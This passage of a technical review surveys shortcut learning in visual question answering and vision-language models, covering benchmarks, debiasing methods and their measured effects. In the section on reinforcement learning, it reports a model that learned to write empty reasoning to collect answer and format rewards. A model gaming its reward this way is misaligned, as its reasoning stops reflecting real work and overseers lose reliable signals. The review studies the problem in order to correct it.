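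The classifiers' scores drop partly because of the form of their output. Training TallyQA's counter to output a quantity, with the rest of its design unchanged, raised its score on simple questions by 6.6 points. A model can also do worse on numbers it has had little training on. This probably hurt the model in *Counting Circuits* that was fine-tuned on one to ten dots and then had to count more than ten.

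Passing the test doesn't prove that a network counts objects one by one, either. If three dogs usually cover more of the picture than one, a network that estimates the count from area will answer 2 for an area in between. Dancette and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the total score fell inside the boxes of the right objects. After training on the original TallyQA, the Spatial Counting Network had 51.4 percent of its score inside those boxes, compared with 27.1 percent for the box-counting component. The new network was better at counting the right objects, though nearly half of its score still came from elsewhere.

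It also did worse than TallyQA's own counter on the original TallyQA, scoring 63.2 percent on simple questions and 47.0 on complex ones, compared with 71.8 and 56.2. TallyQA's counter stayed slightly ahead until the researchers removed more than about 60 percent of the answers of one kind.

A second split changes the set of answers separately for each type of object counted, so "tables" might go with one set of numbers in training and another in the test. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues found in *Learning Reasoning Mechanisms for Unbiased Question-based Counting* that the accuracy of TallyQA's counter fell from 65.5 percent on the original data to 2.0 percent on this split. Drawing answers at random from the training set would have scored 19.5 percent. As with the yes/no questions in VQA-CP, a score that far below guessing must come from a learned rule. A network that saw only the image scored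 21.6 percent, because without the word "tables" it could not learn which numbers usually went with tables. The Spatial Counting Network scored 34.8 percent.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A test can also keep every colour, shape and word familiar and change only how they are combined. Johnson and colleagues made one such test, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), from CLEVR. In the training scenes, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The changed scenes swap these two sets of colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both the training and changed scenes.

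The attention network correctly answered 85 percent of questions about the colours of cubes and cylinders in new scenes with the old pairings, and 51 percent in scenes with the swapped ones. Its accuracy on the colours of spheres stayed about the same, so the new pictures were probably not harder in general. The network had evidently learned to associate certain colours with certain shapes. But it must have used the visible colour some of the time, because giving only colours from the training pairings would have produced a score of 0. Later designs also had trouble with this split, including Transparency by Design, a neural module network from 2018.

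The drop doesn't show what went wrong inside the network. The network may have recognised a red cube and then chosen a more likely colour, which would be a shortcut. Or its features may have blended colour with shape, so that a red cube looked partly like a cylinder and the network failed to find the cube.

Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) did the same with language in *CLOSURE*. CLEVR has questions that compare two objects and phrases that pick out an object by a matching property, such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube", but it never uses such a phrase inside a comparison. CLOSURE does, and it adds several other new combinations while keeping the same kinds of scenes, words and basic operations.

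Networks that had scored 97 to 99 percent on CLEVR often did badly on changed data. In many of them, the fault could lie in the step that translates the question into operations. To check, Bahdanau and colleagues removed that step from a neural module network by giving it the true functional programs, and it still generalised badly. Its modules had learned to work only in the combinations used during training. For example, a "same size" module might produce an output that works for the counting module that usually follows it but not for a comparison module. This failure to generalise doesn't prove that the network skipped the comparison on CLEVR's own questions.

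### Questions with an extra step

TallyQA's split into about 23,000 simple and 16,000 complex test questions is a rougher test of relations. On the original TallyQA, the counting networks score lower on the complex questions than on the simple ones, as expected if they count a whole class of objects. But the two sets contain different questions about different images, and complex questions may involve attributes or types ("How many types of fruits?") instead of relations. The question-only network in the odd-even test scored 13 percent on the simple questions and 29 percent on the complex ones, so the answers are also distributed differently. The drop therefore can't be attributed to relations alone. A cleaner test would ask two questions with different answers about the same picture, such as how many dogs there are and how many are on the sofa.

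Asking several questions about the same picture can also show whether a model's answers are consistent. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) paired reasoning questions with sub-questions about what the picture shows. A model might correctly answer "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but get "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" wrong. In that case, the first answer probably didn't come from the banana's colour. One such pair proves little, because a model that makes independent errors on 10 percent of sub-questions will contradict 10 percent of its correct main answers even if it uses no shortcut.

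*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to counting in photographs with mirrors and glass. One scene shows five cat shapes. Two are reflections, and one of these shows a cat that is also directly in view. The correct counts are five visible appearances, four actual cats, two reflections, and one cat seen both directly and in reflection. A system that counts every cat shape gets only the first count right.

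Five people who each answered all 4,595 questions got every question about a scene right for 96.0 percent of scenes. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, did so for 13.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra for 3.4 percent. The models' accuracy on single questions would be higher, because each scene has seven questions on average. A model that gets each question right 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get all seven right only 13 percent of the time. By the same calculation, people would need to get about 99.4 percent of single questions right to reach 96.0 percent.

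Raising the longer side of the images from 512 to 1,024 pixels increased Qwen3.8-27B's share of fully correct groups from 5.4 to 7.4 percent, but going to 4,096 pixels brought no further gain. Asking all the questions about a scene together raised the share to 24.0 percent, so the model could evidently get more from the images than it did when answering one question at a time. The other questions may have helped by making clear that a cat and its reflection are different things to count.

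### Scores of current models

Models scored low on spatial tests from a year or two ago. On the photographs in *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), the best of the 2025 models scored 54.9 percent on multiple-choice questions, compared with 87.6 percent for people. Those scores are now out of date. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on existing benchmarks, using the models' strongest suitable reasoning settings, and took its human scores from those benchmarks.

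| | Counting | Spatial, 2D | Spatial, 3D and several views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.7 | 96.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 80.3 | 89.1 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 76.1 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 76.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 75.2 |
| People | 94.0 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

GPT-6 Astra has reached human level on 2D spatial questions and is close to it in 3D, but is still 11 points behind in counting. These averages measure what the models can do on common tests, but not how they do it, because the averages don't compare questions where a shortcut works with questions where it fails.

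Tests with generated pictures remove many of the usual clues. Models still do worse than people on these tests, though often while at a disadvantage. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) uses three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the task is to work out which face of an unfolded cube will be opposite a marked one when the cube is folded. In the second, it is to count the blocks in a tower, including hidden blocks that support others. In the third, it is to count the separate grey regions in a grid, where cells that touch only at a corner don't count as connected.

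| Puzzle | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded cubes | 59.3 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Block towers | 33.3 | 18.7 | 68.8 |
| Regions in a grid | 28.3 | 7.3 | 64.3 |

Lin switched reasoning off for both models and gave GPT-5.5 the images at low detail, while the 30 people had unlimited time and could zoom in. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models' best performance. On synthetic dot pictures in *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number 58 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the test condition.

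The gap between people and models is widest for video. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), 20 people counted objects in 104 videos and gave the exact count 90.8 percent of the time on average. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller LLaVA-Video-7B, each scored 26.9 percent. The majority answer among the people was right for every video, so the questions have clear answers. But people could watch for as long as they liked, while the models received only ten frames.

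### Poor sight or a shortcut

A model that uses no shortcuts will still miscount if it can't make out the objects. Paired images help distinguish this failure from a shortcut when both are about equally difficult but the shortcut gives the right answer for only one of them. Failure to make out the objects should cause errors on both images, with varied wrong answers. A shortcut should cause errors mainly on the image where it fails, and the wrong answers should match its predictions, such as "four" for the number of legs on a five-legged animal.

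Suppose a model can make out a relation in 60 percent of pictures and must answer "true" or "false" for all of them. If it guesses in the rest, it will score 80 percent both where a visual cue is right and where it is wrong. If it follows the cue in the rest, it will score 100 percent where the cue is right and 60 percent where it is wrong. On the medium-difficulty scenes of *CueClash*, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0 percent where the cue was right and 61.0 percent where it was wrong, so it was clearly not just guessing when it could not make out the relation.

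Pairs can reveal that a model uses a cue, but they can't show whether it does so because it lacks better information. A model that sees every relation perfectly but still follows the cue in 40 percent of cases would also score 100 percent where the cue is right and 60 percent where it is wrong. To find out why a model uses the cue, researchers have to keep the picture the same and change what they tell the model.

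*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,586 pictures that each suggest a particular wrong number. In one, six bottles stand in packaging with "24" printed on it. The models first get a neutral question, then the same question with a hint that warns about the misleading cue without revealing the count, such as an instruction to ignore numbers written in the image. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the six models gave the right number and how often they gave the suggested wrong one.

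| Model | Right, neutral | Right, with hint | Suggested wrong number, neutral | Suggested wrong number, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1 | 65.2 | 40.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3 | 44.4 | 37.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 25.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 27.5 |

The scores are low by design, since Zhang and colleagues kept a picture only if three slightly older models had all miscounted it. The hint's effect is more informative. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22.1 points, while a general reminder to count carefully added 3.1 and a hint about the wrong trap added 1.7. This suggests that in many of these pictures the model could perceive enough to count correctly but didn't do so without the hint. In crowded scenes, however, no model gained more than 3.4 points, and only about a fifth of the errors matched a suggested number, as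 we would expect from poor perception or plain miscounting.

Some of the gain may come from clarifying the question. "How many apples are there?" could include an apple in a mirror, and changing "are there" to "are visible" throughout raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by 6.7 points. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for pictures with printed numbers, since someone asking how many bottles there are presumably wants a count, not the number on the packaging. Even an irrelevant hint added about 11 points on those pictures. Any reminder to count seems to make the models less likely to copy the printed number.

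Unclear questions can also cause errors that look like failures of perception. Sengupta and colleagues kept the objects in their synthetic pictures in the same places and changed only the background. When asked to count the "distinct objects", Qwen2.5-VL-7B was off by 24 percent on average with plain coloured backgrounds and by 64 percent with patterned ones. When the question named the objects' colour, the errors fell to about 16 and 21 percent, so most of the difference between the backgrounds probably came from uncertainty about what to count. The model still gave the exact count for only 17 percent of the patterned pictures.

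In *CueClash*, Dan gave the models information they might have failed to extract from the image. Without it, on questions about whether an object fits through a gap, GPT-5.5 was 65 points more accurate when the visual cue was right than when it was wrong. Exact pixel measurements in the prompt didn't reduce this difference, which was then 68 points, but adding each object's distance from the camera cut it to 17. GPT-5.5 apparently relied on the cue mostly because it couldn't estimate depth well enough from the image.

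The same remedy helped much less with "between". The three models had pixel measurements and distances that determine the right answer to every question, but they were still 28 to 37 points more accurate when the cue was right. When given an exact rule about angles and the points where the objects touch the ground, they applied it to the flat image instead of working out the angles on the ground. They also used a looser definition of "between" than the test.

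## Removing shortcuts through training data and training objectives

A network learns a shortcut because the shortcut gives right answers in training. Researchers can change the training examples so that the shortcut fails on some of them, or change the *training objective*, the quantity that the network learns to minimise, so that the shortcut helps less. Either change should raise accuracy on data with different statistics without lowering it much on ordinary data.

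### Pairs of similar images

To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed online workers a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original image. The worker picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. A network that is given only the question produces the same answer for both images, so it can be correct for at most one of them.

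The pairs made the answers more varied. Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread, rose by 56 percent on average across the question types. But for 22 percent of the questions, the workers found no suitable image. Sometimes the object was too small to appear in the similar images, and sometimes the other answer was too rare, as when a worker needed a banana that wasn't yellow. So pairing is likely to fail on the questions with the strongest answer priors. In about 9 percent of cases, the most common answer for the new image was still the same as the old one.

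The table shows accuracy on the balanced validation set, in percent, after training on different data.

| Training data | Question-only network | Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| original dataset | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| balanced dataset, cut to the same size | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| balanced dataset, full size | 43.0 | 59.1 |

With the same amount of data, balanced training raised the challenge winner's accuracy by 1.9 points and the question-only network's by almost nothing, so the gain came from better use of the images. Doubling the data raised the challenge winner's accuracy by another 3.1 points. Balanced training also made another attention network better at telling the two images of a pair apart, but it still gave both the same answer 49 percent of the time, down from 60 percent. Goyal and colleagues did not test the models on the original data after balanced training, so it is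 unknown whether balanced training lowers accuracy there.

A cheaper alternative to collecting new images is to sample the existing training examples unevenly, so that all answers to a given type of question appear equally often. Cadene and colleagues tried this on VQA-CP, where the answer frequencies differ between training and testing, and accuracy rose from 38.5 to 42.1 percent.

### RUBi and the colour of a banana

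Cadene and colleagues' own method, RUBi, leaves the data alone and changes the objective. It adds a branch that sees only the question. For each possible answer, the branch outputs a number between 0 and 1, and together these numbers form a mask $m$. During training, the mask multiplies the main network's raw scores $f$, entry by entry, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(f(v,q) \odot m(q)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p_a$$

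Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the right answer. A second loss trains the branch to predict the answer from the question, so that the mask reflects the answer priors. This loss does not train the question encoder, which the branch shares with the main network. After training, the network answers from $f$ alone, without the branch.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?", most bananas in the training set are yellow, and the network can't decide between yellow and green. With made-up scores, the calculation is:

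| | Yellow | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability without the mask | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Mask | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Masked score | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The mask lowers the loss from 0.76 to 0.41 when the banana is yellow and raises it from 0.76 to 1.61 when the banana is green. Cadene and colleagues conclude that the network learns less from examples that can be answered from the question alone and more from the others.

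The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the loss alone, because the mask also scales the corrections that training makes. The correction to the raw score of answer $k$ is proportional to

$$m_k\,(\hat p_k - y_k)$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Without the mask, the sizes of the three corrections add up to 1.06 for either banana. With it, they add up to 0.33 for the yellow banana and 0.72 for the green one. In this example, the network learns less from both pictures than before, but about twice as much from the green banana as from the yellow one.

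RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.5 to 47.1 percent and lowered it on VQA v2 from 63.1 to 61.2. The gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9 to 68.7 percent, and from questions answered with a number, where it rose from 12.8 to 20.3. On all other questions, including those about colour, accuracy stayed at 43.2 percent, even though RUBi's answers about bananas shifted from yellow towards green, as in the test set.

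### Adding the log-probabilities of a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the biased model first and then keep it fixed. For VQA-CP, it sees only the question's type, such as "What color is", and outputs a probability $b$ for each answer. The main network outputs its own probabilities $p$, and training scores the combination:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

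This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling the products to sum to one. Suppose $b$ is 0.80 for yellow, 0.15 for green and 0.05 for white, the true frequencies in the training set. A network that ignores the image does best in ordinary training by copying these frequencies, but when its output is combined with $b$, it does best by giving all three answers the same probability. This is because $b$ already supplies the frequencies, and including them twice would make the combined prediction worse.

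For a green banana, the network has to outweigh the biased model. If the network gives green 0.6, yellow 0.3 and white 0.1, its loss on its own would be 0.51. Multiplying these by the biased model's probabilities gives 0.09 for green, 0.24 for yellow and 0.005 for white, so the combined probability of green is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The network has to favour green over yellow by more than five to one to make them equally likely in the combination. It keeps this strong preference for green at test time, when the biased model is removed.

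On VQA-CP, this simple product raised accuracy only from 39.2 to 39.9 percent. The method assumes that the biased model is equally reliable for all examples with the same right answer. If the main network can detect when the biased model is unreliable, it may learn to cancel out that model's predictions. Clark and colleagues saw this in a text task with three possible answers and an artificial cue. On examples where the cue was random, the network gave the cued answer an average probability of 22.5 percent instead of the 33 percent expected by chance, so it had learned to lower that answer's probability.

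Their solution, *learned mixing*, lets the network decide how much weight the biased model gets:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the example, $h$ is the main network's last hidden layer and $w$ is learned. The weight $g$ is always positive, so the network can strengthen or weaken the biased model's influence but not reverse it. The weight was 5.61 for one training example, "How many animals?" with the answer 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?" with the answer 17.

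The method fails if the network absorbs the bias into $p$ and sets $g$ to zero. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the entropy of $\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which is highest when $g$ is zero and all answers are equally likely. Learned mixing scored 48.7 percent on VQA-CP without the penalty and 52.1 percent with it. However, they chose the penalty's strength on the test set, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

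The penalty also lowers the method's accuracy on ordinary data. On VQA v2, learned mixing scored 63.3 percent without the penalty, close to the plain network's 63.5. Published scores with the penalty are 56.4 and 61.6 percent, 2 to 7 points lower. One reason to expect such losses, according to Clark and colleagues, is that the main network has little left to learn from examples the biased model already gets right, so the method in effect shrinks the training set.

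### Pictures with the evidence removed

Another way to change the data is to remove the evidence for an answer and train the network not to give that answer any more. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, do this automatically. For the question "What color is the man's tie?" and the answer "green", the method works as follows:

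1. List the detected objects whose names are most similar to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Score each object by how strongly the network's probability for "green" responds to small changes in that object's features.
3. Apply softmax to the scores and select the top objects until their combined share exceeds 0.65. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first object has a share of 0.67 and is enough on its own.
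4. Run the network on the selected objects alone. If "green" is among its top answers, treat them as the evidence for it.
5. Remove these objects from the full image and train the network on what is left, with "green" no longer marked as right.

In about half of cases, the method masks a word instead. The model should no longer answer "green" to "What color is the man's [MASK]?" either, because the question could now be about his shirt.

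The fourth step can fail because a network that guesses "green" from the question will do so whichever objects it is shown. If the network selected the shirt by mistake, the shirt would pass the check, and the network would then learn that "green" is wrong for a picture where the green tie is still visible.

Adding these examples to learned mixing with the penalty raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 52.5 to 59.0 percent but lowered it on VQA v2 from 61.6 to 59.9. Without a biased model in training, adding them raised accuracy on VQA-CP only from 39.7 to 41.2. A longer version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), adds *contrastive* training, which uses the versions that keep the evidence as positive examples and the versions without it as negative ones.

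### What reversed guessing can score

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) compares the gains on VQA-CP with random guessing and shows that they are less impressive than they looked. VQA-CP roughly reverses the answer frequencies between training and test, and the paper's simplest method exploits this. It ignores the image and everything in the question except its type. For each question type, it counts the training answers and then guesses at random, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its count. If "yes" is nine times as common as "no" in training, the method guesses "no" nine times out of ten.

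The table compares it with the trained networks, in percent. The learned mixing row uses Chen and colleagues' rerun of the method with the penalty.

| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention over boxes | 63.5 | 39.7 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
| RUBi, on a different network | 61.2 | 47.1 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 |
| Learned mixing | 61.6 | 52.5 | 69.8 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
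| Learned mixing and counterfactual samples | 59.9 | 59.0 | 84.4 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| Reversed random guessing | 27.5 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |

The best trained system scores only about one point higher than reversed guessing on yes/no questions and matches it on number questions. These scores therefore don't establish whether the system looks at the image more or only guesses. The last column is better evidence because guessing scores close to zero there. In that column, learned mixing does no better than the plain network, and adding counterfactual samples raises the score by about two points.

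Teney and colleagues also criticise how researchers measured the accuracy lost on ordinary data. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on its test set. They then retrained the network on VQA v2 to check ordinary performance. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that reverses answer frequencies has little effect there and the lost accuracy hardly shows. A fairer check is to hold back some of VQA-CP's training questions and test the same trained network on both those questions and the test set.

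To demonstrate the difference, Teney and colleagues built a simple method of their own. It pairs each question with an image from another question and adds a penalty for giving the original answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(v,q) + \lambda\,\text{softmax}\big(f(\tilde v, q)\big)_a$$

Here $\tilde v$ is the random image and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the banana question, the penalty trains the network not to answer "yellow" when the picture shows, say, a bus.

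| Strength of the penalty | VQA-CP test | Held-back VQA-CP training questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.8 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 51.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| $\lambda = 12$ | 55.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

The stronger penalty lowered the network's accuracy by 10.5 points on data like its training set, but by only 2.7 points on VQA v2, the usual check. The weaker penalty may still help. On questions other than yes/no and number, it raised test accuracy from 44.0 to 46.0 percent, though it lowered accuracy on the held-back questions from 55.7 to 53.4 percent.

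Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on those other questions and testing the same trained network both in and out of distribution. The methods' poor results on VQA-CE, which keeps the ordinary answer frequencies, support this criticism.

### Hints that point to the wrong place

Some researchers tried to make networks use the right part of the image by training them with human annotations, in which people had marked the regions they needed to answer a question or explained their answers in words. One method, HINT, trains the network so that its answer is most sensitive to the regions people found most important. Another, SCR, penalises the network if the right answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one.

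Both methods gained 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the hints caused these gains. They reversed the hints, so that the least important regions counted as the most important, and in a separate test replaced them with random numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

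| Hints | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| random, new in each pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, the content of the hints made no difference. Versions trained on different hints got the same questions right and wrong about 90 percent of the time. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training objective disturbs what the network has learned and makes it forget the answer priors. Forgetting the priors helps when they are misleading but hurts when they are valid, as on VQA v2.

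If so, any suitable disturbance should work. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that contains no information about the image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how far the network's answer scores $P$ are from a target. The first term uses the right answers $A$ as the target. The second uses zero for every answer, so it penalises the network even when it is right. Applying this penalty to 1 percent of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9 percent. Accuracy on VQA v2 was 62.6 percent, a smaller drop than with human hints.

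The human hints had some effect. HINT lost less accuracy on VQA v2 with human hints than with random ones, and networks trained on human hints relied on a relevant region more often. But even with human hints, only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's depended most on one of the three regions that people had ranked highest.

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) reply that these methods were never tested fairly. A hint can train a network to use the banana only if the features it receives contain a banana, and detectors often miss objects or mislabel them. The methods could be much more effective when Reich and Schultz corrected for these errors in training and testing. Their result suggests that hints can work with good features, but the gains on VQA-CP still aren't evidence of this, since random hints produced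 the same gains.

### Learning from perfect descriptions

Poor vision may also be a reason why networks learn shortcuts. If the detector labels a fork as a knife, a network can't learn to answer a question about the fork by reasoning, but it can still learn which answer is most common. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021), in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, tested this by training an *oracle* network that received the true position and class of every object in GQA's photographs instead of the detector's features.

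The oracle answered 91.5 percent of GQA's validation questions correctly. Its accuracy depended much less on how rare the answer was than the accuracy of a network with ordinary vision did. Kervadec and colleagues take this as evidence that the oracle relies less on shortcuts, and admit that they can't prove it. But a perfect description of the image also makes rare answers easier to recognise, whether or not the network reasons differently.

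An oracle is useless for real pictures, because nobody supplies the description. Kervadec and colleagues therefore transferred what it had learned:

1. Train the oracle on the true objects and their attributes.
2. Copy its parameters into a new network that takes the detector's features, but start the first visual layers from random values, since the input has a different form.
3. If desired, pretrain the new network on a large collection of images and text.
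4. Fine-tune it on ordinary questions and images.

The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks in percent. None of them receives true descriptions at test time. The first two columns come from GQA-OOD.

| Network | Rare answers | Common answers | GQA, all | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 42.9 | 49.5 | 52.4 | not tested |
| with oracle transfer | 48.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 | not tested |
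| pretrained | 47.5 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 69.7 |
| pretrained, with oracle transfer | 48.3 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 70.2 |

Unlike the methods tuned for VQA-CP, oracle transfer improved every score, including those on ordinary data. Without pretraining, the gain was 5.6 points on rare answers and 6.0 on common ones. Kervadec and colleagues argue that the gain on rare answers reflects better reasoning, but since common answers gained about as much, the network seems to have improved in general rather than become less dependent on answer priors. Pretraining alone improved scores almost as much, and adding oracle transfer to it gained only another 0.8 points on rare answers and 0.5 on common ones.

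The benefit also depended on retraining the whole network. On GQA's validation questions, the plain network scored 61.7 percent. The oracle scored 58.8 percent when given the detector's labels with no further training, 61.7 after retraining only its visual layers, and 66.3 after retraining all of its layers. In a follow-up, *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2021) note that much of what the oracle learned is lost in the transfer. They add a loss term that trains the network to predict the sequence of operations each question requires.

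### Rewarding only the final answer

Many VLMs now learn to write out their reasoning through *reinforcement learning*. The model generates several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

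Training makes a response more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model gives eight responses to "What colour is the banana?", six of them correctly say "yellow", and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right response gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Four of the right responses may have described the banana and two may have guessed, but training reinforces all six equally.

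In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 272,600 questions, using one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. The model learned to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions. On a harder question, which asked how many of the eight values in a table were below 0.50, its reasoning became incoherent.

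Their remedy requires the model to describe the image before it reasons. The language part of the same model then tries to answer the question from the description alone. If it succeeds, the response earns an extra reward $r_c$ of 1, and the total is

$$R = r_a + r_f + 0.1\,r_c$$

where $r_a$ rewards the right answer and $r_f$ the right format. In the banana example, suppose only the four responses that described the banana earn the extra reward. They now get +0.65 and the two guesses get +0.43, so training favours looking at the image, though it still encourages guessing.

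A description can earn this reward without containing the answer. If it says only "a banana on a table", the language model may still answer "yellow" from general knowledge when asked the banana's colour. Checking whether the language model can answer without any description would catch this. For a green banana, the description would have to mention the colour, so the reward works best on questions where the usual answer is wrong.

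Xia and colleagues report that the finished model beat GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 on several reasoning benchmarks. When they rewarded only the answer and the format, the model still did slightly better than before training, so shortcuts limited the improvement but did not make the model worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions lowered its scores on three of the four benchmarks.

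These results don't isolate the effect of the descriptions. To allow longer responses, Xia and colleagues also gradually relaxed a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version during training. And the benchmarks test general ability rather than reliance on a particular shortcut.

### When the words and the face disagree

*Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to address a similar shortcut in video models that use the words, voice and face to judge whether a speaker sounds positive or negative. The models tend to follow the words, even when the speaker is obviously being sarcastic. On 620 clips where the words suggest the wrong answer, adding the transcript to a silent video lowered the accuracy of three VLMs by 46 to 53 points.

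CoVeR trains one model to make separate predictions for each clip from the words, the voice and the face, as well as a combined prediction from all three. If the voice or face prediction disagrees with the word prediction, CoVeR leaves the combined prediction for that clip out of training. This may help because the words are usually right in this kind of data, so training on a disagreement would mostly teach the model to ignore the face. RUBi does almost the opposite, giving more weight to examples where the text is misleading.

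Wang and colleagues test models on clips where the words are misleading. To avoid the main problem with VQA-CP, they also test on 280 clips where the words point to the right answer and a facial expression or gesture is misleading. Reversing the answers of a model that reads only the words gives 94.4 percent accuracy on the first set but 0.7 percent on the second.

| Method | Misleading words | Misleading face or gesture |
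|---|---|---|
| Same model without CoVeR | 58.8 | 93.1 |
| CoVeR, normal setting | 61.7 | 93.6 |
| CoVeR, setting for more robustness | 63.0 | 84.8 |

The normal setting also improved results on five ordinary sentiment benchmarks, so it shows no sign of the usual trade-off. But the gain on clips with misleading words is small, and always answering "negative" would score 61.9 percent on them. A more direct measure is how often adding the words makes the model wrong on clips it judges correctly without them. This rate was 32.2 percent before CoVeR and 30.1 percent after. The more robust setting gains another 1.3 points on clips with misleading words but loses 8.8 points on clips where the words are right.

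## Removing shortcuts through architecture

Researchers can change the network, rather than the data or the training objective, so that it has to compare objects, count them one at a time or follow the steps of the question's program. Networks of all three kinds score well, but most of them learn from final answers alone, so a good score doesn't establish that they carry out the intended steps.

### Comparing every pair

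The Relation Network, which Santoro and colleagues tested on Sort-of-CLEVR, applies a small network $g$ to every pair of objects, adds up the outputs and passes the sum to a second network $f$:

$$\text{answer} = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the question vector, and the "objects" $o_i$ are the cells of a convolutional feature map, each tagged with its position. A cell may contain a cube, part of a cube, bare floor or two things at once.

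For example, the question might be "How many cubes are left of the sphere?" and the scene might contain a sphere and three cubes, two of them left of the sphere. If $g$ outputs 1 when the first object is a cube, the second is the sphere and the first is further left, and 0 otherwise, then its outputs over all ordered pairs sum to 2, the correct answer. The sum is a pooling step, like the averages in soft attention, but here the objects are compared before pooling.

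On CLEVR, the Relation Network scored 95.5 percent, compared with 92.6 percent for people and 76.6 percent for the attention network that Santoro and colleagues retrained with better settings. On counting questions, the Relation Network scored 90.1 percent and the attention network scored 64.4 percent.

The design allows comparison but doesn't require it. If $g$ outputs 1 whenever the first object is a cube, regardless of the second, it outputs 1 for 12 of the 16 ordered pairs (including each object's pair with itself). Then $f$ can divide 12 by 4 and answer 3, the number of cubes in the whole scene. The number of cells in a feature map is fixed, so dividing by it is easy to learn. A Relation Network can count the whole class too, and only training data in which that count is often wrong will discourage this shortcut.

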